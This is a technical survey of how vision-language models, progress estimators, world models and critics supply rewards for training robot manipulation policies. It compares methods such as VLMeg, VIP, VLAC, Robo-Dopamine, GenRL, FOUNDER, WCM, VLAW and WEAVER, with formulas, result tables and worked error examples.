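1. Before training, the researchers fine-tune a video generator on three to five successful recordings of the task. At the start of each episode, it takes the first camera image and generates a video of the robot succeeding from there.
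2. During the episode, a small image encoder compares each camera image with the later frames of the generated video. Unless at least one image reaches a cosine similarity of 0.95, the episode gets no query and no success reward.
3. If an image passes this gate, the method waits for the episode to end and selects the most similar image from any point in it.
4. GPT-5.5 receives the starting image, the last generated frame and the selected image. It returns 1 if the selected image shows the completed task and 0 if it doesn't.

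The verdict R applies to every step of the episode, alongside a dense exploration reward for following the generated video:

r_t = r_expl,t + 10R

In a test by Liu and colleagues on a faucet task, the reference images raised accuracy from 42% to 100%. The test had only 20 images, ten of successes and ten of failures in which the arm was in the right position but the faucet had not moved. They describe the task as closing a faucet in the main text but as opening one in the appendix. One answer per image can't give 42% accuracy on 20 images, so that figure may be an average over repeated queries. The reference images came from a real recording, so the test did not show whether generated images would work as well.

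Another 20 images showed the arm in positions unlike those in the recording. Although nothing blocked the view, GPT-5.5 recognised only 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, which is no better than chance overall. This is why the method selects the image closest to the generated success rather than the last image, which may show the arm in an unfamiliar position or hiding the object.

On 12 Meta-World tasks trained from scratch, VLMeg outperformed RoboReward, Robometer, VLAC, Robo-Dopamine and a version of Robo-Dopamine fine-tuned on the same few recordings. Several of these other models did well on easier tasks such as closing a door. VLMeg also outperformed RoboReward on three tasks with a real arm (closing a drawer, putting an apple on a plate and stacking cubes), where RoboReward did not reliably distinguish near misses from successes. People could guide the arm during training,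 so the robot was not learning from the reward alone, but they had to intervene less often as training progressed and VLMeg's success rate rose.

The setup of the simulated comparison also gave VLMeg an advantage. Its exploration reward changed from moment to moment, while RoboReward, VLAC and Robo-Dopamine each scored the episode once, after it ended, and every step received that same score. VLAC and Robo-Dopamine measure progress between images, so using a single score discarded much of their information about when progress happened.

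VLMeg needs both parts of its reward. When Liu and colleagues removed the VLM, the exploration reward could give high scores to an arm that copied the right movements without moving the object. When they removed the exploration reward, successes were too rare for efficient learning.

### Does the starting policy explain the conflict?

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, pretrained policies learned better when the VLM was asked about progress. RoboStep and VLMeg trained policies from scratch and got better results by asking for confirmation. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that dense VLM rewards suit pretrained policies but guide untrained ones poorly.

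The starting policy matters because a random policy may never earn a yes-or-no reward. In the RoboStep comparison, rewarding only task completion gave an average of 8.8%. But this difficulty should make progress estimates more useful when training from scratch, so it cannot explain why confirmation did better there.

SOLE-R1 is also a counterexample, because its progress scores alone were enough to train policies from scratch on many tasks. Schroeder and colleagues also used it to teach new tasks to a pretrained policy. But in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, policies trained with SOLE-R1 averaged only 16.3% on Meta-World. They queried it every 64 steps with the same settings for every task, and they note that it is particularly sensitive to such choices.

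RoboReward's results are hard to compare for the same reason. Lee and colleagues gave its grade as a reward only at the end of each episode, while Liu and colleagues gave it at every step. Zhang and colleagues queried RoboReward every ten steps, although it was trained to grade an episode's final state.

The source of the moment-to-moment guidance explains more of the conflict. RoboStep gets it from programs that read the simulator, and VLMeg gets it from generated video. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, demonstrations had already taught the policy much of the task, whereas SOLE-R1 has to provide all the guidance itself. A fair test would fine-tune one VLM to answer both questions, then use each answer to train both randomly initialized and pretrained policies, keeping any other guidance the same.

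### Query cost and delay

Querying a model every q steps takes about H/q queries for an episode of H steps. A 250-step episode takes 25 queries when q is 10 and about four when q is 64. VLMeg needs at most one query, while RoboStep needs at least one for each completed step, plus one for each rejected request.

If the model is slower than the robot, the steps between scores still need rewards. *Large Reward Models* repeats the latest score until the next query. A mistake then lasts for the whole interval, so a score of 0.9 that should have been 0.2 adds 7 to the total reward over ten steps. Schroeder and colleagues interpolate between scores, which gives smoother rewards but requires waiting for the next score. Longer answers also increase the delay. SOLE-R1 writes out its reasoning before each score, while the progress model from *Large Reward Models* learned from written reasoning but outputs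 only the score.

Querying the model once per episode greatly reduces the number of queries. Lee and colleagues trained on a real robot for 6,000 steps, in episodes of up to 70 steps. If every episode had run to its limit, querying once per episode would have taken about 86 queries, compared with about 600 at one query every ten steps.

VLMeg makes few queries early in training, when almost no episode resembles a success, and more as the policy improves. This makes it practical to use a large proprietary model. On four tasks, training with GPT-5.5 produced much better policies than training with Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a smaller open model. But this gating did not make training faster overall. A 300,000-step run with VLMeg took 6.6 hours, including 3.1 hours of video generation, compared with 5.2 hours for RoboReward and 5.5 for Robo-Dopamine.

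More queries can also make the policy worse. When RoboStep queried its VLM on a timer, average success on ten Meta-World tasks was 12.7% with a query every 16 steps, 23.6% with one every 64 and 31.4% with one every 128. Each query on an incomplete task step gives the VLM another chance to accept it by mistake. If that chance were 10% each time and the errors were independent, 15 queries would produce at least one false acceptance 79% of the time. But waiting too long can hold back a policy that is ready for the next task step. On five ManiSkill tasks, querying every 16 steps worked better than every eight or every 32.

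### When a completed step is undone

Suppose the robot opens the drawer and then knocks it shut. A progress model should lower its score at the next query if it detects the change. RoboReward's grade depends on the final state, so it should be low, but it does not show when the mistake happened. VLMeg may select an image from when the drawer was open and reward the whole episode as a success. This is correct if the drawer only had to open at some point, but a false positive if it had to stay open.

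In RoboStep's main experiments, the step number can only increase. If the gripper slips off the handle while pulling, the pulling program stays active and the programs for reaching and grasping stay off. The term M may lower the reward when the grasp is lost, but the policy still receives the step number for pulling.

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy on four ManiSkill tasks. While trained policies were partway through an episode, they dropped the object or moved the target. Every three steps, Qwen3.5-9B compared the current image with one from before the disturbance and could move the step number back. The policies recovered and finished the task in 152 of 200 episodes, compared with three of 200 when the step number could not go back. With the correct step number from the simulator, they recovered in 153. The VLM chose the correct earlier step within ten steps of the disturbance in 165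 episodes.

The policies did no further learning in this test, so it did not show whether moving the step number back would work in a training reward. If a policy could collect a step's bonus again after each move back, it could earn more by repeatedly undoing and redoing that step than by finishing the task.

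## Tying the reward to what actions change

A camera image shows how a scene looks, but not how many actions the robot still needs to finish the task. Suppose the robot has to put a cup in a glass-fronted cabinet. A cup just outside the closed door looks almost like a cup inside, but the robot still has to open the door, pick up the cup and put it in. A cup at the far end of the counter looks less like success, yet the robot may need fewer actions to finish if the door is already open.

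A scene can also look finished without being stable. A can may sit on a cube only because the gripper is holding it there, and a fully pressed button may spring back because it didn't lock. Zhang and colleagues add in their survey of progress rewards that similar images can mean different things depending on what came before. If the task is to open a drawer and shut it again, the first and last images are the same.

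The methods in this section try to correct for this by learning how scenes change over time. Some build that knowledge into the reward, and others into the network that predicts future reward.

### Distance measured in steps

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a method that trains an image encoder so that the distance between two embeddings reflects how long it takes to get from one scene to the other. VIP learns from first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks, without text or a record of the actions.

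Using VIP as a reward requires an image of the goal. Let d(o) be the distance between the embeddings of image o and the goal image. The reward for a step from o to o′ is d(o) − d(o′), which is how much closer the step brought the robot to the goal in embedding space.

During training, VIP treats every clip as an attempt to reach its own last frame, at a cost of 1 for each frame before that. The distance should then equal the discounted number of frames remaining, which for n frames is (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.98, for example, 10 frames count as about 9 and 100 frames as about 43. The loss, in the form that a follow-up paper on LIV gives it, is

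L = (1 − γ) E[d(first frame)] + log E[exp(1 + γ d(o′) − d(o))]

where o and o′ are successive frames from the same clip. The first term pulls the start of the clip towards the goal. The second penalises any frame that is less than one step farther from the goal than the frame after it. Suppose γ is close to 1 and the later frame is at distance 9. If the earlier frame is at distance 10, the exponential is about 1, but if it is at distance 8, the exponential rises to about 7.4. The two terms together favour the smallest distances that still count every step.

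This assumes that each clip heads towards its last frame. If a person pauses or takes a detour, the loss counts those frames as necessary steps. The derivation also assumes deterministic dynamics, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The steps are also those of a person, so the method may underestimate how far a two-fingered gripper is from opening a jar that a human hand opens in a second.

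Ma and colleagues tested VIP in FrankaKitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, on 12 tasks filmed from three viewpoints each. A planner tried 32 action sequences at a time in the simulator and used the reward to choose among them. With VIP's reward, it solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could try more sequences. With rewards from other image encoders, more search often made the results worse. More search should help if the reward is sound, so a decline suggests that the planner was choosing sequences that the reward wrongly scored highly. In reinforcement learning, the success rate was 40% with VIP's reward and zero with a sparse reward.

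On a real arm, Ma and colleagues trained policies on about 20 demonstrations per task, giving more weight to actions that VIP rewarded. This raised success over plain behaviour cloning from 20% to 90% for folding a towel and from 10% to 60% for placing a toy melon, with ten trials each. When they trained VIP's encoder on only those 20 demonstrations, all the policies failed, so the variety of the human videos was essential.

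VIP needs a goal image, which is inconvenient if the task has not yet been done in that room. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to written instructions. LIV starts from CLIP and trains on 90,000 annotated clips of people working in kitchens. It combines the VIP loss with CLIP's loss, which matches the last frame of each clip to its description. This places the description near the image of the outcome, so the distance from the current image to the description should also shrink as the task advances.

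LIV can detect some wasted movement. In a video of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, LIV's measure of the distance to the goal rose when the robot lifted the hat needlessly high. A label based on elapsed time would have counted that movement as progress. LIV had never been trained on robot video. Its scores were less smooth for written goals than for goal images.

Without further training, the scores were a poor basis for planning. The table shows how often a planner succeeded with a written instruction, before and after fine-tuning on recordings from the same simulator:

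| Reward model | FrankaKitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| LIV | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 20.0% | 55.2% |

The second and third rows start from the same model and use the same recordings, so the difference between them comes from the loss. CLIP's loss uses only the last frame of each clip, while LIV's also uses the earlier frames.

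### Comparing two moments

VLAC and Robo-Dopamine, which served as baselines for VLMeg, score the change between two images. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give VLAC an earlier image, a later image and an instruction. VLAC returns a reward that is positive if the later image shows the task closer to completion and negative if it shows the task further from completion.

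The training labels come from the order of frames in successful videos. For frame i of a video with T frames, and another frame Δt later, the label is

c = Δt / (T − i)

VLAC's label for a pair of frames is the share of the remaining video that the step between them covers. Going from frame 20 to frame 60 of 100 gives 40/80, or 0.5. Swapping the order of the images gives a negative label. If fewer than 1% of the pixels differ, the label is 0, so standing still earns no reward. In 5% of the samples, the instruction belongs to another video and the label is also 0. VLAC also learns to predict whether the task is done, using frames from the first 80% and last 5% of each video. Frames in between get no completion label because the moment of completion is uncertain.

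VLAC's training data include over 3,000 hours of human video and 1,200 hours of public robot recordings. On four real-robot tasks, policies trained with its reward improved from about 30% to about 90% success within 200 episodes. With human help during training, success reached as high as 100%. VLAC can also output robot actions when prompted. This makes it convenient to train, but the reward model and the policy may then share weaknesses.

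Like VIP, VLAC assumes that its videos show efficient work, with progress rising over time. Its scores for consecutive segments don't add up to the score for the whole video. In a 100-frame video, going from frame 0 to 50 scores 0.5 and going from 50 to 100 scores 1, but going from 0 to 100 also scores 1. The published formula also has no useful lower limit for backward moves, since going from frame 90 to frame 10 scores −8.

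Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, keep the numbers within bounds by treating gains and losses differently. Let Φ be progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The model predicts a *hop* from one state p to another state q:

- for a gain, H = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / (1 − Φ(p)), the share of the remaining task that the step completes;
- for a loss, H = (Φ(q) − Φ(p)) / Φ(p), the share of earlier progress that the step undoes.

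Rising from 0.5 to 0.75 is a hop of 0.5, and falling from 0.5 to 0.25 is a hop of −0.5. The model receives the task description, images of the start and the goal, and images from before and after the step, taken by several cameras. People marked the boundaries between subtasks in the training recordings, and the labels increase evenly within each subtask. The training set contains 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video.

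Adding up predicted differences to track progress through an episode also adds up their errors. Suppose a drawer sticks halfway, at Φ = 0.5, while the arm keeps tugging, and the model wrongly predicts a gain of 0.05 in each of the next 20 comparisons. Adding those gains would bring the estimate to 1.5, even though a completed task is 1. If the model instead predicts hops of 0.05, each one removes 5% of what remains, and the estimate is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95²⁰, or 0.82, which is within the scale but still far above the true value of 0.5.

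Tan and colleagues therefore add two estimates that don't depend on a chain. One compares the current images with the start of the episode, and the other with the goal. The method averages both with the step-by-step estimate, and the next step starts from that average.

| Method | Estimate after 20 comparisons (truth: 0.50) |
|---|---|
| Adding differences | 1.50 |
| Compounding hops | 0.82 |
| Averaging with the other two estimates, if both are correct | 0.51 |

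The last row depends on those two estimates being right. As an optional safeguard, the method compares them, because they tend to diverge in unfamiliar scenes. When they disagree, the method gives the new evidence less weight and stays close to the previous estimate. This should catch some false positives, but both estimates come from the same network, and they could agree on a mistake that no camera shows.

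After fine-tuning on a single demonstration of a new task, Tan and colleagues' model helped a real robot raise its success rate from near zero to 95% in about 150 episodes, or roughly an hour of practice. They used the model's estimates for potential-based shaping, a way of adding progress rewards that a later section explains. On a difficult insertion, the model followed human progress labels more closely than VLAC did and clearly penalized misalignment.

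### Translating the goal into a world model

VLAC and Robo-Dopamine learn about change mainly from videos of other robots and people. A *world model* can learn about it from the agent's own experience. It predicts what the agent will observe next from the current state and an action, usually as a compact vector called a latent state. The policy can then train on these predictions without moving the robot. However, the world model can't interpret instructions, and a VLM that can interpret them doesn't model the effects of this particular robot's actions.

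Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) connected a VLM to a world model in *GenRL*. They collected recordings of simulated agents exploring and practising tasks, with no rewards or descriptions. The world model learned to predict each next latent state and to reconstruct the image from it. A second network, the connector, learned to turn the VLM's embedding of an eight-frame clip into the world model's sequence of latent states for that clip.

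Without a further step, GenRL can take a video as its goal but not a sentence, because its VLM, like CLIP, embeds text and images in separate regions. Mazzaglia and colleagues had no captions to train on, so they added random noise to the video embeddings and trained a small network to remove it. They expected this network to treat a text embedding as a noisy video embedding and move it close to the embedding of a matching video.

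An instruction such as "run" becomes a short sequence of target states. The policy trains inside the world model, and its reward is the cosine similarity between each predicted state and the corresponding target state. If the agent starts on the ground, it may need more than eight frames to get up, so the method first finds the point in the predicted future that best matches the start of the target sequence.

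On 14 tasks that the recordings covered, GenRL scored 0.80 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert. An alternative that used the same VLM and a world model, but compared predicted embeddings directly with the instruction, scored 0.70. The best method without a world model scored 0.41. GenRL could also learn new tasks from randomly chosen latent states, without the original recordings and with only a small drop in performance. The world model can turn the target states back into images, so before training begins, a person can check how the system has interpreted an instruction.

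In GenRL, the dynamics determine which futures the policy can train on, but the reward still depends on how closely its states resemble the target states. Each latent state describes a single image, and the target states often show slight movement even when the task is to reach a still position. Mazzaglia and colleagues report weaker results on some of these static tasks and on visually complex scenes.

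Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FOUNDER*, made two changes. They kept information about earlier observations in the world model's states, and mapped the instruction to a single goal state instead of a sequence. They also replaced cosine similarity with *temporal distance*, the predicted number of steps from the current state z to the goal state z_g:

r = −D(z, z_g)

The network D learns from pairs of states in the recordings. The training target is c/T for two states c steps apart in a sequence of length T, and 1, the maximum, for two states from different recordings. The second target teaches D that unrelated states are far apart, but it is wrong whenever two recordings pass through nearly the same state.

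Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on 19 tasks, using the same scale as GenRL:

| Task | GenRL | GenRL with temporal distance | FOUNDER with cosine similarity | FOUNDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah: run | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Quadruped: run | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Kitchen: turn on the light | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen: burner | 0.35 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
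| All 19 tasks | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The GenRL agent sometimes waved its arm near the light switch without flipping it. Either change alone fixed this, but running required both. With cosine similarity, an agent told to run could stand still, presumably because its pose resembled the goal. Temporal distance did not always help, and FOUNDER did better on the burner task without it. The comparison also depends on the recordings and training set-up, as GenRL scored 0.46 on the light task in its own paper.

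FOUNDER's reward also tracked the true reward more closely across seven movement tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.12 for GenRL and −0.02 for FOUNDER with cosine similarity. When Wang and colleagues converted the reward into a success detector, it produced no false positives but missed about half of the successes. They argue that missing successes is better than reporting false ones.

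FOUNDER can also take its goal from a video of a different body. It did best on 11 of 12 such tasks, such as making a cheetah-like robot copy a two-legged walker. In Minecraft, it beat GenRL on three of five tasks and did about as well on the other two. But Wang and colleagues note that it can't ground anything missing from its recordings. If no recording contains an open cabinet, the network has no suitable state to use as the goal. Most of the tasks were also short.

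### Critics that predict what comes next

Knowledge of the dynamics can also go into the *critic*, such as the value network in PPO. A critic estimates future reward but doesn't define success. If reward is mistakenly given for opening the upper drawer, an accurate critic will assign high values to movements that lead to opening it.

Critics for VLAs usually receive a single image and so have no information about motion. Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *WCM*, built a World Critic Model that receives several recent frames and the instruction. From these it estimates the value of the situation, and with the robot's next action it also predicts the next latent state. Its loss has three parts:

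L = (V̂ − G)² + λ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + η L_reg

V̂ is the estimated value, and G is the return the robot later received. ẑ′ and z′ are the predicted and actual next latent states. The last term keeps the latent states spread out. Without it, the network could make prediction trivial by representing every image the same way. Fei and colleagues left this term out when the critic used a VLA's existing image features.

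The reward depends only on the outcome. In simulation, it is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the real-robot experiments, it is 0 for success and -300 for failure, before the researchers rescale the returns.

On ManiSkill tasks, replacing the usual critic with WCM raised the success of one VLA, π0.5, from 90.9% to 91.9% in familiar conditions and from 49.3% to 64.4% in unfamiliar ones. For another, OpenVLA-OFT, the gains were only about one percentage point in both. On a real arm, the researchers tested seven tasks, including folding cloth and picking sushi off a moving belt. These are the combined success rates over 350 trials per policy:

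| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | With a single-frame critic | With WCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 27% | 48% | 57% |
| π0.5 | 43% | 63% | 73% |

The two critics in the real-robot test were different networks, so the gain may not come entirely from predicting the future. In the simulations, which offer a cleaner comparison, Fei and colleagues gave the critic more frames but removed the prediction term by setting λ to 0, and the extra history did not help. With prediction, three frames worked best on average, perhaps because three positions are enough to show acceleration. The best values of λ were between 0.3 and 0.5. Changing λ altered the success rate by up to 10.6 percentage points in unfamiliar conditions but only 2.7 in familiar ones.

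A failure in cloth folding shows why history matters. Policies trained with the single-frame critic tended to drive the gripper into the table until the motors stalled, because successful grasps happen at table height and a still image of the gripper pressed against the table looks promising. WCM's estimates dropped when the gripper hit the table, and the policies trained with it moved more smoothly. In one simulated comparison, Fei and colleagues also found that a policy trained without a critic (with every value set to zero) did better in unfamiliar conditions than one trained with an ordinary critic, and about as well in familiar conditions.

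More frames don't help if the decisive change is invisible. When a robot presses a locking button, the resistance grows as the button goes down and suddenly disappears when it locks, but the camera images may look almost the same. *Imagine-RL* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) therefore added torque readings from the robot's joints.

Imagine-RL builds on DSRL, the algorithm used in the real-arm experiments with RoboReward and Robometer. For each sequence of actions the policy might take, a world model predicts image features and torques for the next ten time steps, or a third of a second. The critic estimates the sequence's value from these predictions and recent observations. The weight on each new prediction depends on how closely the previous ones matched what happened. If their relative error was ρ, the weight is e^−ρ, with a minimum of 0.05. An error of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.90, and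 an error of 2 gives 0.14.

Here too, the researchers set the reward separately, giving −1 for each decision along the way, 5 for success and −50 for a severe failure. They tested the method on four two-armed tasks: connecting a socket plug, connecting a USB plug, pressing a button and inserting a peg. After 100 episodes of practice, average success was 23.6% higher than with DSRL, apparently in relative terms.

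Hu and colleagues also measured how well each critic separated successes from failures, using ten of each per task. The average gap between the two groups' values grew from 0.98 to 1.23 standard deviations. It grew least on the button task, from 0.47 to 0.51, although they use that task as their main example of contact that vision misses. Compared with DSRL, the new critic adds torque, history and predictions together, so these results don't show how much the torque readings contributed. The world model's errors increase with every step it predicts, and a prediction of a third of a second may be too short to show whether a plug will stay in once the gripper lets go.

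## Scoring predicted futures from a world model

Imagine-RL predicts a third of a second ahead to help its critic, but a video world model can predict a whole attempt at a task. A VLM can then score the predicted video as it would real footage. GenRL and FOUNDER also trained policies inside a world model, but they needed a network to translate each instruction into the world model's states. A VLM can take the instruction and the video as input directly.

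### The training loop

For a task such as opening a drawer, the loop usually goes like this:

1. The system takes a starting image recorded by a real robot's camera.
2. The policy receives the image and the instruction, and chooses a short sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the camera images that would follow from those actions.
4. The policy receives the latest predicted image and chooses again. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the attempt ends.
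5. A judge, often a VLM, decides whether the predicted video shows the drawer open.
6. The training algorithm makes the actions from successful attempts more likely.

In a world model, the policy can start from the same image any number of times, and nobody has to reset the scene between attempts. But the score now depends on two learned models, so it can be wrong if the world model mispredicts what the actions would do or if the vision-language model misreads the predicted video.

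### VLAW: correcting an over-optimistic world model

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this loop to a real robot arm on five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. They started with the VLA π0.5 and Ctrl-World, an existing world model trained on the DROID recordings.

World models trained on demonstrations tend to be over-optimistic. In almost every demonstration, when the gripper closes on an object, the object moves with it, so a model that has seen few failed grasps can easily predict success even for actions that would miss. Small details of contact, which often decide the outcome, are also hard to predict.

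To correct this, Guo and colleagues had the policy make 50 real attempts at each kind of task. A person recorded whether each attempt succeeded when resetting the scene. The researchers then trained the world model further on these attempts, mixed with the original DROID data to avoid overfitting to the new recordings.

They tested the result on 50 short clips in which the robot touched or moved something. The world model received the first image and the recorded actions, and they compared the outcome it predicted with what had really happened:

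| World model's additional training | Real successes predicted as successes | Real failures predicted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Expert demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

When trained only on demonstrations, the world model wrongly predicted success for more than half of the failed attempts. Adding the policy's own attempts to the training data nearly eliminated this error but led to two more missed successes.

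### Why the judge needs to be strict

The judge in VLAW is Qwen3-VL-4B, a general VLM that is also the base of the smaller RoboReward model. It was not accurate enough without further training, so Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the success labels from the first round of real attempts. It receives 16 frames of an attempt and a question about whether the robot completed the instruction.

Even then, its plain yes-or-no answers accepted too many failures. The researchers therefore read the probability of the word "yes" and accepted an attempt only if this exceeded 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

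| Rule | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted attempts that were successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no | 15 of 22 | 8 of 18 | 65% |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 of 22 | 2 of 18 | 83% |

The stricter rule rejects more than half of the successes. This is reasonable when the world model can generate 500 attempts per task, because rejecting a success only wastes some computation, while the policy learns to copy any failure that is accepted. However, the test accepted only 12 attempts, two of which were failures, so the long-run share of failures among accepted attempts could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 45%.

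The policy update itself is simple. The policy learns to copy the successful attempts, both real and predicted, and ignores the failures. Guo and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice, collecting new real attempts with the improved policy. These are the average success rates on the real robot:

| Method | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Copying real successes only | 65% | 75% |
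| VLAW, copying real and predicted successes | 74% | 87% |

The starting policy succeeded 46% of the time, and DSRL 50%. Most of VLAW's improvement therefore came from the real attempts, and the predicted ones added about 12 percentage points. Both methods in the table used the same number of real attempts, so that gain is a fair measure of what the world model and judge contributed. It was largest for drawing a circle (78% compared with 56%) and smallest for opening a book and stacking blocks (four points each). Each single-task figure comes from 50 real trials (ten for DSRL).

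### When to stop and what to reward

VLAW judges an attempt after it ends. *World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses its judge to decide when to end the attempt. The judge combines LLaVA, a VLM whose weights stay fixed, with a small trained network called a reward head. After each predicted image, it estimates the probability that the robot has completed the task. The attempt ends when this probability exceeds 0.5, and its value then becomes the reward for the whole attempt.

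Stopping matters because a policy can finish a task and then undo it. In one example, the robot put a wine bottle on a cabinet but kept moving and spoiled the result. On LIBERO, the best existing policy averaged 65.4% success when it had to continue for the full time limit. World-Env, which stopped when its judge detected success, averaged 74.9%. But as in Baumli and colleagues' experiments, a false positive from the judge ends the attempt early.

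With only five demonstrations per task, training in World-Env raised the average success rate on LIBERO from 74.9% to 79.6%. A method that trained in the benchmark's own simulator reached about 79.2%, so the learned environment worked as well as the simulator in this case. But World-Env also depended on that simulator for extra attempts to train the world model and labels to train the judge. On a real robot arm, World-Env raised the average success rate across four tasks from 25% to 42.5%.

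*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) judges predicted attempts with a video classifier that is smaller than a VLM and trained on real attempts at each task. The last eight frames of a successful attempt are examples of success. Earlier clips from successful attempts, and any clips from failed ones, are examples of failure. The classifier accepts a predicted attempt if any eight-frame window scores above a threshold. Its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted attempts that succeeded with the share of successful attempts it accepted, was above 0.95 on every task. It can't follow a new instruction, though, so each new task needs new labelled attempts.

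WMPO updates the policy with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several attempts from the same starting point. If R is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the judge accepts two attempts out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has −0.58. If one of the accepted attempts actually failed, half of the positive advantage reinforces the wrong behaviour.

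If all eight attempts get the same verdict, their rewards don't show which attempts were better. WMPO discards such groups and generates more. World-Env avoids the problem by using probabilities as rewards, since these usually differ even between two failures. The difference helps only if the probability reflects how close each attempt came to success, but the reward head learned from yes-or-no labels, which don't record this.

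Zhu and colleagues also trained their world model on the policy's own attempts. In simulation, 128 of these attempts per task raised average success from 33.6% to 47.1%, and 1,280 raised it to 57.6%. The best alternative reached 42.4% with 1,280 attempts. When a real robot had to fit a square part over a stick with 5 mm of clearance, its success rate over 30 trials rose from 53% to 70%, or about five more successes.

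### How the two errors combine

Suppose the gripper slips off a drawer handle, but the world model predicts that the drawer opens. A judge that labels the predicted video a success is correct about the video, but the policy still gets a reward for a failure. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because the error is in the world model's prediction.

The rates in this example are invented. A policy makes 1,000 predicted attempts, of which 300 would succeed on the real robot and 700 would fail. The world model shows a success for 90% of the attempts that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. The judge accepts 70% of the videos that show a success and 10% of those that show a failure.

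- Of the 300 attempts that would succeed, the video shows 270 successes and 30 failures. The judge accepts 189 and 3 of these, or 192 in total.
- Of the 700 that would fail, the video shows 140 successes and 560 failures. The judge accepts 98 and 56 of these, or 154 in total.

So 154 of the 346 accepted attempts, or 45%, would fail on the robot. The next table shows what happens with a stricter judge that accepts 45% of videos that show a success and 2% of those that show a failure, or with a world model that shows false successes only 5% of the time.

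| World model | Judge | Accepted, would succeed | Accepted, would fail | Share that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 192 | 154 | 45% |
| Original | Stricter | 122 | 74 | 38% |
| Improved | Original | 192 | 91 | 32% |
| Improved | Stricter | 122 | 29 | 19% |

Either improvement alone leaves many false successes. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in World-Env when they removed the reward head, the extra training data for the world model, or both. Without the reward head, the judge was an untrained VLM that answered yes or no. These are averages over the four groups of LIBERO tasks:

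| World model's training data | Untrained VLM as judge | Trained reward head |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 64.8% | 65.9% |
| Demonstrations and the policy's attempts, including failures | 71.2% | 79.6% |

The trained judge added only about one point when the world model had never seen failures, but more than eight points when it had.

The invented example also assumes fixed error rates, but these can rise as the policy trains, a problem that the next section covers.

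In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to catch these combined errors directly. Their system, RAW-Dream, is especially prone to them because its world model was trained without data from the target tasks and its judge is Qwen3-VL with no further training. They observed "ghosting", in which the world model put objects from the first image back into later ones, which could mislead the judge.

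RAW-Dream's world model generates video from random noise, so the same actions can produce different videos. When the judge accepts an attempt, RAW-Dream replays the attempt's actions with new noise and has the judge evaluate the new video. If the judge rejects it, RAW-Dream leaves the attempt out of the policy update. In the invented example, if both models' errors were independent between the two runs, this check would cut the share of false successes from 45% to about 22%. But if the world model always predicts that the drawer follows the gripper, both videos will show the same false success, and the replay won't detect it.

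RAW-Dream improved success on LIBERO by 8.9 percentage points over a policy trained with one demonstration per task, and on real robots by 21.7 points over a policy trained with three. The world model for the real robots learned from varied play data, in which the robot handled objects without working on the target tasks.

### Moving the judge into the world model

Turning predictions into images and sending them to a VLM takes time. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid both steps when scoring. Their world model, WEAVER, predicts latent states, and a small reward head scores each state directly, given the instruction. They trained the head to reproduce Robometer's scores on the DROID recordings, a method called *distillation*. A distilled model is much faster than the original, but it also reproduces the original's mistakes, and Jain and colleagues list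 noisy Robometer scores among their limitations.

WEAVER also has a critic, V, that estimates the rewards beyond the end of a prediction. For a prediction of H steps, the estimated advantage is

A = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴV(z_H) − V(z₀)

where r₁ to r_H are the predicted rewards, z₀ is the current latent state and z_H is the last predicted one. WEAVER predicts the results of several action sequences from the same state. If the best one has an advantage above a small positive threshold, the policy learns to copy it. The threshold prevents the policy from learning the best of several bad options.

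Jain and colleagues checked the world model by replaying the actions from real attempts at five tasks and having people judge the predicted videos. After the model was trained on 50 real attempts per task, the success rates in its predicted videos had a correlation of 0.87 with the real ones. This is good evidence that the predictions are accurate, but it doesn't test the reward head, because people judged the videos. They checked the head by comparing its scores with Robometer's on real recordings the head had not been trained on.

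Before that extra training, WEAVER and Ctrl-World tended to underestimate how often the policy succeeded. For example, Ctrl-World failed to predict that a towel would end up inside a basket. An inaccurate world model can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. If it underestimates success, some successful attempts go unrewarded, which slows learning but doesn't teach the policy to fail.

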